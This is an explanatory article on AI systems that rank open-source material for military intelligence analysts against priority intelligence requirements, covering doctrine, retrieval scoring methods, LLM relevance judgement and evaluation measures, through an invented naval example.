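# AI systems that recommend open-source material to intelligence analysts: how they work, how they fail and how to design them

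## What intelligence requirements are and why analysts are given recommended reading

An intelligence recommender is software that selects publicly available articles, posts and reports for an analyst and ranks them by likely usefulness. The analyst works for a commander or a government department with a decision to make, and reads to answer a written question about that decision. Armed forces call the most important of these questions priority intelligence requirements, or PIRs. More public material appears in a day than any staff can read, so where a staff uses such software, it largely determines what its analysts see. But the software may rank the most important article too low for anyone to reach, analysts may accept a bad list or ignore a good one, and an adversary may plant stories for the software to find.

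### From a commander's decision to a question

In U.S. Army doctrine, intelligence requirements start with a decision that the commander expects to face. While planning an operation, the staff plays it through against the enemy's likely moves and marks the points at which the commander will have to choose between courses of action. The commander then identifies the information essential to each choice. *ATP 2-01* (2014), the Army's manual on planning information collection until it was replaced in 2021, divides these critical requirements into questions about the commander's own forces and priority intelligence requirements (PIRs), which concern the enemy, the terrain and weather, and the civilian population. Each requirement belongs to a single commander and a single operation, and the staff records the latest time at which an answer would still be useful. Commanders keep PIRs few so that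 their limited collection resources go to what they most need to know.

In an invented example, a naval commander must soon decide whether to send supply ships close along the coast of a state called Arvenia or by a longer route out at sea. Missiles at the Arvenian port of Maren could reach ships on the shorter route. The commander's priority intelligence requirement (PIR) is "Will Arvenia move coastal missile units to the port of Maren within the next 30 days?"

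Nobody can look up what Arvenia will do, or send a drone or a linguist to find out. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025), a paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, observes that PIRs are often too broad for daily work and describes how current doctrine breaks them down. Analysts first list indicators, which are observable signs that would count for or against a possible answer. An indicator is still too loose to direct collection, so the staff turns it into specific information requirements (SIRs), each of which fixes what to find out, where and by when. The "where" is called a named area of interest, which the U.S. Army's dictionary of terms, *FM 1-02.1*, defines as a place, or a node or link in a system, against which someone can collect the information that will satisfy an SIR. The port, the coast road and the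 railway into Maren would all qualify.

| Indicator | Specific information requirement | Public material that might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials clear space at the port | Has the port authority closed any quay, road or stretch of shore at Maren since the start of the month? | Port notices, local news |
| Launch vehicles travel towards the coast | Have heavy military transporters used the road or railway into Maren this week? | Residents' videos, notices of rail disruption |
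| Crews prepare launch sites | Has anyone laid new hard standing or put up fencing on the high ground above the port in the past 30 days? | Commercial satellite images, building tenders |
| The missile units are busy elsewhere (counts against a move) | Are the units at their home bases, or exercising in another district, this week? | Army newspapers, soldiers' posts |

Different people are responsible for different parts of such a table. Cline and colleagues want the fusion cell, which combines reports from every kind of source, to write the PIRs and indicators, and specialists in each kind of collection to write the SIRs, overseen by the collection managers. The U.S. Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), also requires analysts and collection managers to confer before they close a PIR as answered. A training course for peacekeepers, *PKISR Requirements Management and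 Prioritisation*, teaches a scheme close to the American one, in which students translate PIRs into SIRs and then into "essential elements of information".

Practice falls short of this. Drawing on observations from Army command exercises, Cline and colleagues list underdeveloped PIRs, infrequent updates and poor coordination within the intelligence staff. These problems matter for any recommender built on PIRs. If the commander chose the sea route last Tuesday and nobody withdrew the question about Maren, even a perfect ranking of articles about Maren is useless.

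### What counts as open-source material, and how much of it there is

Open-source material is information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as news, social media, public records and commercial imagery. It becomes open-source intelligence (OSINT) when someone uses it to answer a requirement. *An Army Introduction to Open Source Intelligence*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the Army's 2012 definition, which ties OSINT to "a specific intelligence and information requirement". For example, a local newspaper from Maren is publicly available information, and a paragraph in an intelligence report that draws on it is OSINT. The Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin, an Army journal, treats data that companies sell, called commercially available information, as a separate category.

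The U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2025-15 Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities* (2025) separates research from collection. Intelligence personnel are doing research while they only view public material, and they begin to collect once they copy, save or use it. An analyst scrolling through a list of recommendations is therefore doing research until she saves an article, at which point the Army's rules on intelligence activities apply. Only trained and authorised personnel may carry out OSINT collection tasks and reporting, and commanders must ensure that everyone uses authorised sources, beginning with a list that the Army's intelligence command maintains. For an Army user, policy as well as technology therefore limits which documents a recommender can choose from, and an unauthorised forum is excluded even if its members have posted about Maren.

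The amount of material that remains is still enormous. The Department of Defense's *OSINT Strategy 2024–2028* (2023), which aims to make OSINT the "first resort" for decision-makers, counts 200 million active websites and says the global stock of digital data doubles every two years. Such totals are rough. The department also says each person produces enough data every day to fill 234 phones of 64 gigabytes. That is about 15 terabytes, roughly what common estimates of world data output would give per person for a whole year. Most of that data is also video and machine traffic that no analyst would read. Still, the growth is not in dispute. Federal News Network reported that agencies were struggling to prioritise an "explosion" of public and commercial data, and Cline and colleagues describe division and corps staffs already overwhelmed by the output of their own military sensors.

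The reading load for one question is a more useful measure. Suppose 10,000 articles arrive in a week from the sources available to the staff working on Maren, and 100 of them are relevant to the requirement. At two minutes an article, reading them all takes 333 hours, the full working week of more than eight people. Reading only the relevant 100 takes three hours and twenty minutes. The case for a recommender depends on the difference between those two times and on how many of the 100 it finds.

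### Searching, alerting and recommending

An analyst using a search engine types a query and gets back what matches it. *Recommender Systems for the Department of Defense and Intelligence Community* (Gadepally, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) calls this "pull" and contrasts it with the "push" of a recommender, which offers items the analyst hasn't asked for. Pull works well when the analyst knows what to ask. She will try "missile" and "Maren" together, but she is less likely to type the name of a haulage firm whose permit for oversized night loads is the only public trace of a launcher being moved.

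An alert is a stored query that runs automatically and notifies the analyst when something new matches. This saves her from retyping the query, but the alert treats every match the same, including the hundredth reprint of a wire story, and the query doesn't change until somebody rewrites it. A recommender selects and ranks items for a user without needing a new query each time. It may use the text of the PIR, the indicators, what the analyst opened last week, or all of these.

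Gadepally and colleagues define a recommender more narrowly, excluding any system that ignores past user behaviour. They see learning from behaviour as attractive because users never have to spell out the rules by which they choose. The wider definition suits intelligence work better. A staff that receives a new PIR has no past behaviour on that question for a system to learn from, but it does have a written statement of what it wants, which shoppers and film viewers rarely supply.

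They also insist that filtering, in their sense, ranks information by priority and deletes nothing. Every article does stay in the database, but a reader given a ranked list of 10,000 articles is very unlikely to reach number 4,000.

### From Luhn's profiles to the Lincoln Laboratory

In 1958, decades before the web, the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn proposed routing new documents automatically to the people in an organisation who could use them. His article, *A Business Intelligence System*, described a machine that would count the words in each document and reduce it to a pattern. The machine would hold a similar pattern, called an interest profile, for every person or section, and notify those whose profiles were close enough to the document's pattern. When someone ordered the full document, the system would record the order and use it to update that reader's profile. Luhn's design had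 nearly every part of a modern recommender, including learning from what people pick.

American intelligence agencies helped to pay for this research in the 1990s. The TIPSTER programme, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency with the CIA and other agencies, funded work on finding relevant documents and extracting facts from them. It also supported the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992 and at which research groups test their systems on the same documents and questions. In TREC's routing task, the questions stayed fixed while the documents were new, as they are for a staff with a standing PIR. The filtering task, which began in 1995, was harder because the system had to decide whether to deliver each document as it arrived, without waiting to compare it with later ones. From 1998, an adaptive version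 told the system whether a document was relevant only if the system had delivered it. The system therefore could not learn from relevant documents it held back, and analysts' tools that learn from clicks have the same limitation today.

TREC also gave the field a workable test of relevance. Assessors imagined they were writing a report on the topic and marked a document relevant if they would use any of it in the report. The 100 relevant articles about Maren meet this test, but some of them may be wrong and many will repeat each other.

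In 2016, Gadepally and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory argued for using recommender systems, already long established in online shopping, in defence and intelligence. They pointed to cyber defence, where small teams watch hundreds of websites for news of software flaws, and to the retailer Target, where security software reported a break-in but staff ignored the alert among the false alarms. They illustrated the method with an invented example of five analysts and six documents. One analyst has rated four of the documents and not seen the other two. The program finds the two colleagues whose past ratings are most like hers and uses their scores to predict that she would rate one unseen document 4.75 out of 5 and the other below 3, so it recommends the first.

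The more durable part of their article is about why success in commerce does not simply carry over to intelligence. A shop knows that a recommendation worked when the customer buys, but an intelligence staff has no comparable way to tell whether the reading made the mission likelier to succeed. Mistakes can do far more harm than a lost sale, and the harm is hard to measure. Adversaries keep changing, while government software has long development cycles, which leave fewer chances to improve it gradually. One advantage is that the users tend to be experts who work with the system every day and could handle controls that would confuse a shopper. The lack of a clear measure of success matters most, because designers fall back on clicks, ratings and samples that people have judged by hand, all of which are stand-ins for what the commander needed.

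### Precision and recall

The two usual measures of a list, precision and recall, come from this line of research. Precision is the share of the items shown that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items in the collection that are shown. Suppose 100 of the week's 10,000 articles bear on the Maren analyst's requirement, and the recommender shows the analyst 50 articles, 40 of which are relevant. Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

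She can check precision by reading the list, but she cannot check recall, because the 60 relevant articles she did not get are scattered among 9,950 that she never saw. A list that is 80% relevant therefore seems good to her. Raising one measure also tends to lower the other. Showing her all 10,000 articles would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 1%, which amounts to having no recommender. Which measure matters more depends on the decision. If one article about a launcher on the coast road would change the ships' route, a staff should accept many irrelevant articles to get it.

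### Whether analyst and software make a team

Much of the research on how people work with such systems is called human-AI teaming, a term that implies more than useful software. In a 2022 report for the Air Force, a committee of the US National Academies used "human-AI team" for people and AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, and added that the people should be in charge. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, the engineer David Woods and colleagues argued that for a machine to be a "team player", the people working with it must be able to predict what it will do and redirect it, and both sides must maintain a shared understanding of the task.

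A ranked list does little of this. Software that met the standard would detect that the analyst had stopped attributing the port closures to a festival and begun to see them as preparation, and it would change what it recommended to her. It might warn her, without being asked, that nothing in the week's material covers the launch sites, so the absence of reports on that indicator is not evidence either way. It would also apply her corrections from then on.

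Some researchers think calling machines "teammates" does harm, even as an aspiration. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, writing about robots in 2007, argued that people expect teammates to share their goals and put the group's needs before their own, and that machines without humanlike mental models or a sense of self will fail those expectations and lose people's trust. They preferred to design for the complementary strengths of people and robots. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the metaphor pushes designers to imitate colleagues instead of building powerful tools under clear human control, and that people remain responsible whatever the software is called. The Department of Defense's strategy puts the "center of gravity" of OSINT in human operators, whom machines will augment, but a few sentences later it also describes the "teaming" of machine translation with native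 speakers.

Shneiderman's argument is stronger for most recommenders, because a program that ranks articles has no stake in whether the ships get through. But the teaming researchers offer a sounder way to measure performance, which is to assess the analyst and the software together. A better list may not improve the analyst's answer if she reads it carelessly or not at all.

Trust and reliance are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Trust is the analyst's attitude towards the system, and reliance is what she does with its output. An analyst with a briefing in an hour may consider the recommender mediocre and still read only its top ten articles, so her trust is low but her reliance is nearly total. A colleague may admire the system but run his own searches every morning out of habit. Anyone who used a trust questionnaire to measure reliance would wrongly conclude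 that he depends on the system more than she does.

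## From a written requirement to a ranked list of articles

The software produces the ranked list in three steps. It turns the written requirement into a query, scores every article against it, and selects which high-scoring articles to show and in what order. Mistakes in an early step are hard to correct later. For example, if nothing in the query concerns road transport, an article about a haulage permit is unlikely to score highly under any scoring method.

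### Turning the requirement into a query

The simplest method keeps only the distinctive words of the requirement. "Will Arvenia move coastal missile units to the port of Maren within the next 30 days?" becomes *Arvenia, coastal, missile, units, port, Maren*. A search for those words will find opinion columns on Arvenian defence policy, but it is much worse at finding the evidence the naval staff wants. Suppose the port authority publishes this notice: "Quay 4 closed to all vehicles from the 12th to the 26th. Fish traders please use the north gate." The notice directly answers one of the staff's specific information requirements (SIRs), but it doesn't contain "missile", "coastal", "units" or "Arvenia". Neither does a railway's apology for delays or a tender for fencing. People who write about preparations mostly describe the inconvenience, and many of them don't know what the preparations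 are for.

Query expansion is meant to close this gap by adding related terms, such as "launcher", "transporter", "anti-ship", and the local spelling of Maren. The terms can come from a thesaurus, frequent words in the first results, or a large language model (LLM). Each added term can also bring in irrelevant articles. For example, "battery" is the right word for a group of launchers, but it also matches articles about electric cars.

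In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) measured how expansion by an LLM affects the quality of search results. They used BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,398 questions from science forums, programming and mathematics. According to *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), BRIGHT is difficult because the right document is often unlike the question, and only a chain of reasoning connects them. The Maren notice presents the same difficulty. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues used nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results from 0 to 100. A relevant document counts 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth, and the score is the total as a percentage of the highest possible total.

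BM25, a standard word-matching formula, scored 14.5 with the original questions and 27.0 after GPT-4 rewrote them to spell out the intermediate reasoning. The best system in the comparison gained much less, from 29.4 to 32.3, presumably because its training already covered some of that reasoning. Results on programming and competition mathematics got slightly worse whichever of the five LLMs rewrote the questions, because those questions were already precise and the extra text diluted them. A PIR resembles the forum questions more than the programming ones, because it is short and leaves out the steps between the question and the evidence. Rewriting should therefore help with PIRs, though BRIGHT contains none.

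An LLM can go further and split the requirement into sub-questions. Given the PIR about Maren, it might produce "Which roads can carry a launcher?" and "Who would notice one?" But a staff that follows doctrine has already done this in its SIRs, and the people responsible for the requirement have checked them. It is safer to run a separate query for each SIR and use the LLM only to suggest wordings, because an LLM's own breakdown might omit the railway without anyone noticing. For the closed quay, useful wordings would include "berth unavailable", "no mooring" and "restricted area".

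### Searching from an example

Analysts often find it easier to recognise a useful document than to describe one. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a tool called Delve for this situation. The analyst picks one document, and Delve recommends others based on both their contents and the paths people took while browsing. Gadepally and colleagues report that Delve clearly outperformed recommendations based on word frequencies alone.

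The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, based its BETTER programme on searching from examples. *An Interactive Query Generation Assistant using LLM-based Prompt Modification and User Feedback* (2023) describes the task, in which a system is given example documents in English and must find relevant ones in Arabic, Persian, Chinese, Korean and Russian. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the test queries. Each query combines a narrative, a passage describing what the analyst wants, with short extracts that illustrate it. The format suits an intelligence staff because the PIR and its SIRs can serve as the narrative and last month's best article as the example.

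The staff still has to find the first example. According to *QueryBuilder* (2024), the people who prepare such queries typically have to read many documents. The tool it describes shortens this work by first searching an English collection with a plain list of words. The user marks useful sentences in the results, and the system searches the foreign-language collection with the refined query. An analyst working on Maren could look for English reports of an earlier missile deployment in another country, mark the sentences about closed quays and night convoys, and use them to search the Arvenian press. She would have to leave out incidental details, because if the earlier deployment happened during a storm, sentences that mention the storm may lead the system to return weather reports.

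A query can also describe an event instead of a topic. The system in *Massively Multi-Lingual Event Understanding* (2023) extracts events from foreign-language text, recording who did what and where, and converts an English query into the same structure. One sample query is for acts of communication by Angela Merkel about Ukraine. The index stores each place's country, so a search for Iran also finds events in Tehran. That would help with local reports from Maren, which rarely name Arvenia because their readers live there. The ranking combines two confidence scores, one for whether the event was extracted correctly and one for whether the foreign phrase matches the English one, so an error in either can lower a good article's rank.

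### Criteria that change during the search

All of these methods treat the requirement as settled when the search begins, but Duncan, Miller and Borghetti (2023), in *Analysis and Requirement Generation for Defense Intelligence Search*, found that in practice it isn't. They studied people who search for documents for intelligence organisations, and they use the term "value structure" for the weighted criteria by which a searcher judges what is worth having. The criteria cover the information wanted, where it is likely to be and how reliable the sources are. An expert starts with a rough set and revises it as she reads, so the criteria change during the search and only she knows what they are.

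For example, on Monday the Maren analyst rejects a story about a cancelled seafood festival. On Wednesday she learns that Quay 4, where the festival was due to take place, has the only ramp strong enough for a launcher. The story is now one of the best items in the collection, but a system that only adds new articles to her list won't bring it back.

Duncan and colleagues therefore want the software to show the current criteria, let the searcher edit them, and reassess the documents already collected whenever the criteria change. It would then alert her to documents that had become important. The researchers also found that experts ran many queries and merged the results by hand because their tools treated each query as a separate job, so the proposed design collects all the results in a single pool.

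The evidence for this is thin. It consists of interviews with two specialists, who had 40 years of experience between them, and the lead author's own seven years in intelligence. The study produced design requirements, but it doesn't establish how often criteria change or how much good material searchers lose as a result. Still, the problem follows from the nature of the work, since analysts read to learn, and what they learn changes what they look for. Any fixed set of relevance labels is therefore suspect as a test of a recommender, because the labels record what somebody wanted at one moment.

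### Scoring by words

BM25 dates from the 1990s and remains the standard way to score documents by the words they share with a query. For a query *q* and a document *d*, it adds up a contribution from each query term *t*:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ avgdl)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a term raises the score, and b controls how much a long document's length lowers it. Common settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

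Suppose "missile" occurs in 200 of the week's 10,000 articles, "Maren" in 400, "port" in 1,500 and "Arvenia" in 6,000. A common version of IDF gives them weights of 3.91, 3.22, 1.90 and 0.51. In an article of average length, a word that occurs once adds its weight to the article's score. A word that occurs three times adds 1.57 times its weight, and further repetition can't raise this above 2.2 times.

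- An opinion column has "missile" and "Arvenia" three times each, and "Maren" and "port" once each. It scores 12.1.
- The notice about Quay 4, including its letterhead, has "Maren" twice and "port" three times. It scores 7.4.
- A football report has "Maren" three times and "port" once. It scores 7.0.

For simplicity, these scores assume that all three articles are of average length. The column, which may contain nothing new, scores much higher than the other two, and the notice scores barely higher than the football article. This error is typical of BM25, which does not distinguish words that matter from words that merely occur, and does not count synonyms.

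BM25 needs very little computing power, and anyone can see why an article scored as it did. In tests by Abdallah and colleagues, it indexed about 7,950 documents a second and answered a query in 62 milliseconds without a graphics processor. At that rate, it would index the week's 10,000 articles in just over a second.

### Scoring by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network produces from a piece of text. Training adjusts the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for every article in advance and one for the query when it arrives, and then compares them by cosine similarity:

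cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line is the product of their lengths as vectors. The answer is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, a query of (4, 3) and an article of (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. An article of (−3, 4) would score 0 for the same query.

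Embeddings can connect "launcher" with "missile vehicle" although the words differ. They also capture general subject matter well, which leads to their typical error of matching articles that have the right subject but the wrong details. An article about last year's missile exercise at a different Arvenian port is close to the requirement in every respect except the place and date, which are what the commander needs. Rare names are especially difficult because a model trained on little text about Maren may represent it as a generic port.

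Models that need more computing are not reliably better. On BRIGHT, Abdallah and colleagues found that E5-Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 17.9 and indexed 13 documents a second. Diver, a smaller model trained for questions that require reasoning, scored 29.4 and indexed 68 documents a second. At those rates, on a server with powerful graphics processors, a batch of 10,000 documents would take E5-Mistral about 13 minutes and Diver about two and a half. Either is fast enough for a weekly intake, but the difference becomes serious when a staff wants to re-index ten years of archives.

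Some embedding models accept only 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, and ignore the rest of an article. Such a model would miss a resident's mention of the transporter in the last paragraph of a long feature. E5-Mistral's score on eight BRIGHT tasks rose from 15.8 to 44.2 when it received whole web pages instead of short passages. Some of that gain came from having fewer items to search, so it overstates the benefit of longer input. Staff choosing a model for long articles should still check its limit.

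Small wording changes can also alter the results. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced words in the queries with synonyms, the score of ReasonIR, one of the reasoning models, fell from 24.1 to 18.7, while a general-purpose model improved slightly. A staff could run the same check by replacing "missile" with "rocket" in the PIR and seeing how much of the list changes.

Because word matching and embeddings make different mistakes, many systems combine them, most simply by putting both scores on the same scale and averaging them. Averaging raised one weaker embedding model's score from 13.7 to 17.2 and another's from 18.3 to 23.1, but it lowered ReasonIR's from 24.1 to 21.2, because BM25 promoted articles that shared words with the query and little else. The combination therefore needs testing with the particular model. For Maren, some word matching is worth keeping even if benchmark scores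 favor dropping it, because an exact match on the name of a small port is valuable.

None of these scores measures the probability that the search worked. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top result's score predicted that a relevant document would appear in the first ten. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BM25 did best, at 0.60. If an interface shows "92% match" beside an article, the number is a similarity score, but the analyst will probably read it as a probability.

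### Relevance judgements by a language model

BM25 and embeddings reduce the article to numbers before the query arrives. An LLM can instead process the requirement and the article together and output a judgement, such as "relevant", "not relevant" or a score from 1 to 5. It can also take account of instructions like "closures at the port count even if the article gives an innocent reason".

*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) measured how much difference this makes when texts are only implicitly relevant to a query. One of its five collections contains 72,122 English-language tweets about a conflict that began in February 2026. Each query describes an attitude that the relevant tweets imply but don't state. Systems based on words or embeddings scored poorly, and so did an LLM agent that ran several searches in succession. GPT-5.2 picked out the relevant tweets far more reliably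 when the researchers placed them in a large pool of plausible wrong ones. The same pattern held for mathematical problems and transcripts of congressional hearings.

A model trained specifically for such queries has narrowed the gap only a little. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) reports that it scores 17.7 out of 100 on the tweets and 28.1 on the hearings, which is better than the searching agent but still low.

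Two features of the benchmark probably exaggerate the LLM's advantage. GPT-5 helped to decide which tweets were relevant, so GPT-5.2 was partly scored on how well it matched a closely related model. The researchers also wrote the queries to avoid the documents' vocabulary, which makes word matching look worse than it would on an ordinary mix of queries. The port notice also differs from the tweets, because it has no hidden meaning and recognising its relevance requires knowing what a missile unit needs. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the most common design, in which a method that needs little computation picks a few hundred candidates and an LLM ranks them. The LLM can't rank an article that the first method left out.

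#### How well language models sort threat reports

The test closest to an analyst's daily sorting comes from computer security. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 488 open-source articles from the work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence team. An LLM had to accept or reject each article, depending on whether it gave usable information about a threat and its target. The LLM then had to give each accepted article a priority, following a table that ranks, for example, a phishing campaign against a whole country above the defacement of a website. Security experts had already made the same decisions.

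| Model, given the full article | Precision | Recall | Time for all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 100% | 13 minutes |
| o3-mini | 38% | 93% | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the company's data | 27% | 98% | 1 hour 41 minutes |

The models missed very few relevant articles but accepted far too many irrelevant ones. The published percentages are consistent only with the experts having accepted 99 of the 488 articles, so accepting everything would have given a precision of 20%. GPT-4o accepted 326 articles, with a precision of 30%. It removed a third of the articles without losing any that the experts had accepted, which is useful but much less impressive than "100% recall" suggests. The models' priorities matched the experts' in 55% to 60% of cases. Further training on the company's security data, including past sorting decisions, raised that figure slightly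 but lowered precision.

Precision would fall much further on the Maren collection, where 1% of the articles are relevant instead of 20%. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 58% of the articles that the experts had rejected (227 of 389). At that error rate, it would accept about 5,800 of the week's 9,900 irrelevant articles along with the 100 relevant ones, for a precision under 2%. That estimate is too low, because the company's rejected articles were mostly near misses from security sources, while the Maren collection includes many articles about football and recipes that any LLM can reject. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also well behind current models. Still, at any given error rate, precision falls as relevant articles become rarer.

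Other work at Lincoln Laboratory suggests that a narrow filter can do well even when only 1% of the material is relevant. Gadepally and colleagues describe CHARIOT, which looks for discussions of cyber attacks on social media. From a stream with that share of relevant material, its trained statistical classifier produced output that was 78% relevant, compared with 43% for a list of keywords. These figures measure only precision, not how many relevant discussions the filter missed. Cyber attacks are also a permanent subject for which a laboratory can gather plenty of labelled examples, whereas the question about Maren lasts 30 days.

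*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no shared benchmark that would allow a fair comparison between systems. It also shows how much the choice of test matters. GPT-4o scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72%, but these scores would be a very misleading guide to the results in the table above. The paper concludes that LLMs can support collection and sorting for now, as long as analysts verify the output.

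#### What it costs to score every article

In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o needed about 1.6 seconds and 2,950 tokens for each full article. At that rate, scoring the 10,000 Maren articles would take four and a half hours one after another, or much less in parallel, and use some 30 million tokens. That is thousands of times slower than BM25, but still practical when ships depend on the answer. Tchuindjo and colleagues ran a small LLM over more than 500,000 conversations, each about the length of a news article, to build one of their test collections. A staff with one important PIR and a weekly intake of this size can therefore skip the fast first stage and have an LLM score every article.

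The cost multiplies when a staff has 20 requirements or an archive of several million articles. *OBLIQ-Bench* used an LLM to process each document once and describe a particular attribute, such as the attitude a tweet implied, and then grouped the documents by those short descriptions. A recommender could reduce the cost in a similar way, by recording what physical activity each article reports, with the place and date, and searching those records for every requirement. A record such as "Quay closed to vehicles, Maren, two weeks" is much easier to find than the original notice. But someone must choose the attributes in advance, and the analyst's criteria may later change to include something nobody recorded.

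Secrecy can matter more than cost when choosing an LLM. An outside company that hosts the model receives the PIR with every article, and the PIR reveals what the commander is worried about. Some of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed describe this as unacceptable for sensitive work and recommend running models on the organisation's own computers. That may rule out the strongest models, so a staff should test the one it can use. LLM rankers can also favour machine-written text, which an adversary could exploit.

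### Recommending what colleagues chose

Online shops often ignore the content of an item and recommend what similar customers chose. This is collaborative filtering, and the example by Gadepally and colleagues with five analysts and six documents shows the arithmetic. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the program first subtracts each analyst's average rating from her scores. It then compares analysts by cosine similarity, as if their ratings were embeddings. The two colleagues most like Analyst 1 have similarities of 0.85 and 0.71 to her. They rated Document 5 at 0.83 and 0.67 above their own averages. Her average is 4, so the prediction is:

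4 + (0.85 × 0.83 + 0.71 × 0.67) ÷ (0.85 + 0.71) ≈ 4.75

The calculation doesn't depend on what Document 5 is about. That is a great strength for films and music, where taste is hard to put into words, but the method has several problems for intelligence work. The first is the small number of users. Gadepally and colleagues contrast the millions or billions of users a company can learn from with the hundreds or thousands available in defence. A single question may have only three analysts working on it. If each of them reads 50 different articles in a week, they will have rated 150 of the 10,000, and the method can't score the other 9,850.

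Restricted access shrinks the data further, because analysts in different compartments may not be allowed to know what their colleagues are reading, and a recommendation can reveal it. If articles about one haulage firm suddenly appear on everybody's list, a careful reader can infer that another team is interested in the firm. Gadepally and colleagues warn that users might reverse-engineer a system in this way, or learn which inputs will make it recommend an item to a colleague.

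New material is also a problem. A film stays in a catalogue for years and gathers ratings, but a port notice matters on the morning it appears, before anyone has rated it. When the commander issues a new PIR, ratings made under the old one may favour the wrong articles. Even with plenty of data, agreement between colleagues isn't evidence of relevance. If all three analysts overlook the railway, the method will rank articles about it low for each of them.

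Colleagues' choices are still useful for a few narrower jobs. An analyst starting the night shift would like to see what the day shift saved. Gadepally et al. also suggest guiding novices along the search paths of experienced analysts. This needs only a few good examples.

### Putting the list together

Sorting the articles by score doesn't produce a good list, because news repeats itself. If a wire agency reports that Arvenia's defence minister has visited Maren, 40 newspapers may print the story, and 40 almost identical scores will fill the top 40 places. In 1998 the computer scientists Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a remedy called maximal marginal relevance. It builds the list one article at a time and, at each step, adds the article *d* with the highest value of:

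λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

The first part is the article's similarity to the query. The second is its similarity to the closest match *s* already on the list. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 removes the penalty for repetition.

Suppose the article on the minister's visit is already ranked first and λ is 0.7. A reprint has a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.98 to the first article, so its value is 0.7 × 0.89 − 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.33. A notice about night closures on the railway has a relevance of only 0.62, but its similarity to the first article is 0.15, so its value is 0.39 and it ranks second. With λ at 0.9, the reprint would rank second instead, with a value of 0.70 to the notice's 0.54. λ has no correct setting, and should probably depend on whether the analyst is surveying the subject or pursuing one lead.

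The formula penalises similar text, which is a bigger flaw in intelligence than in shopping because two independent witnesses to the same event produce similar text. If residents of two different streets each post that a long military vehicle passed at 2 a.m., the second post is valuable because it confirms the first, yet the formula ranks it lower. The formula can also push down a denial or correction, which tends to repeat most of the story it corrects. A better design groups the copies of a story under one heading, shows how many there are and where they came from, and penalises only copies that share an origin.

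The software can also vary the list by ranking the articles separately for each SIR and taking the best from each in turn. The analyst then sees something on the port, the roads and railway, the launch sites and the missile units' home bases, even if the port alone produced the 50 highest scores. This is especially useful for the home bases, because an army newspaper article that places the units on exercise in another district is evidence against a move but may not mention Maren.

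### What the finished list contains

Suppose the Maren recommender presents its top 200 articles, of which 60 are relevant. Precision is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The collection has 100 relevant articles, so recall is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. A random selection of 200 would contain about two relevant articles, so the system finds about 30 times as many as chance would. However, seven in ten of the articles it shows the analyst are still irrelevant and waste her time.

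Precision and recall describe a list cut off at a particular length, and the same ranking gives different figures at other lengths. If the top 50 are the list of 50 with 40 relevant articles described earlier, the choice looks like this, at two minutes an article:

| Articles shown | Relevant | Precision | Recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
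| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 333 hours |

Reading 200 articles instead of 50 takes the analyst five more hours and yields 20 more relevant articles, or one every 15 minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 20 contain. She should have stopped at 50 if they are all reprints of reports on the minister's visit, but if one is the notice about Quay 4, it may be the most useful thing she reads all week. Precision and recall are the same in both cases because they count every relevant article equally.

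In a real week nobody would know that the collection held 100 relevant articles, and the staff would have to estimate the number by sampling the articles the system left out. The analyst also has to decide where to stop before she knows what is further down the list, and the scores aren't reliable enough for her to judge. In practice the length of the list usually depends on how much time she has before the briefing.

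## Learning from the analyst's choices: the ALFRED studies

Recommending what colleagues chose works badly on a staff of three. A recommender can instead learn from each analyst's own choices, meaning what she has accepted, rejected or passed over. The clearest published example for PIRs is ALFRED, which the company Aptima developed for Army analysts. In *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) describe the system and the tests they ran on it under a US Air Force contract.

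### What the analyst sees

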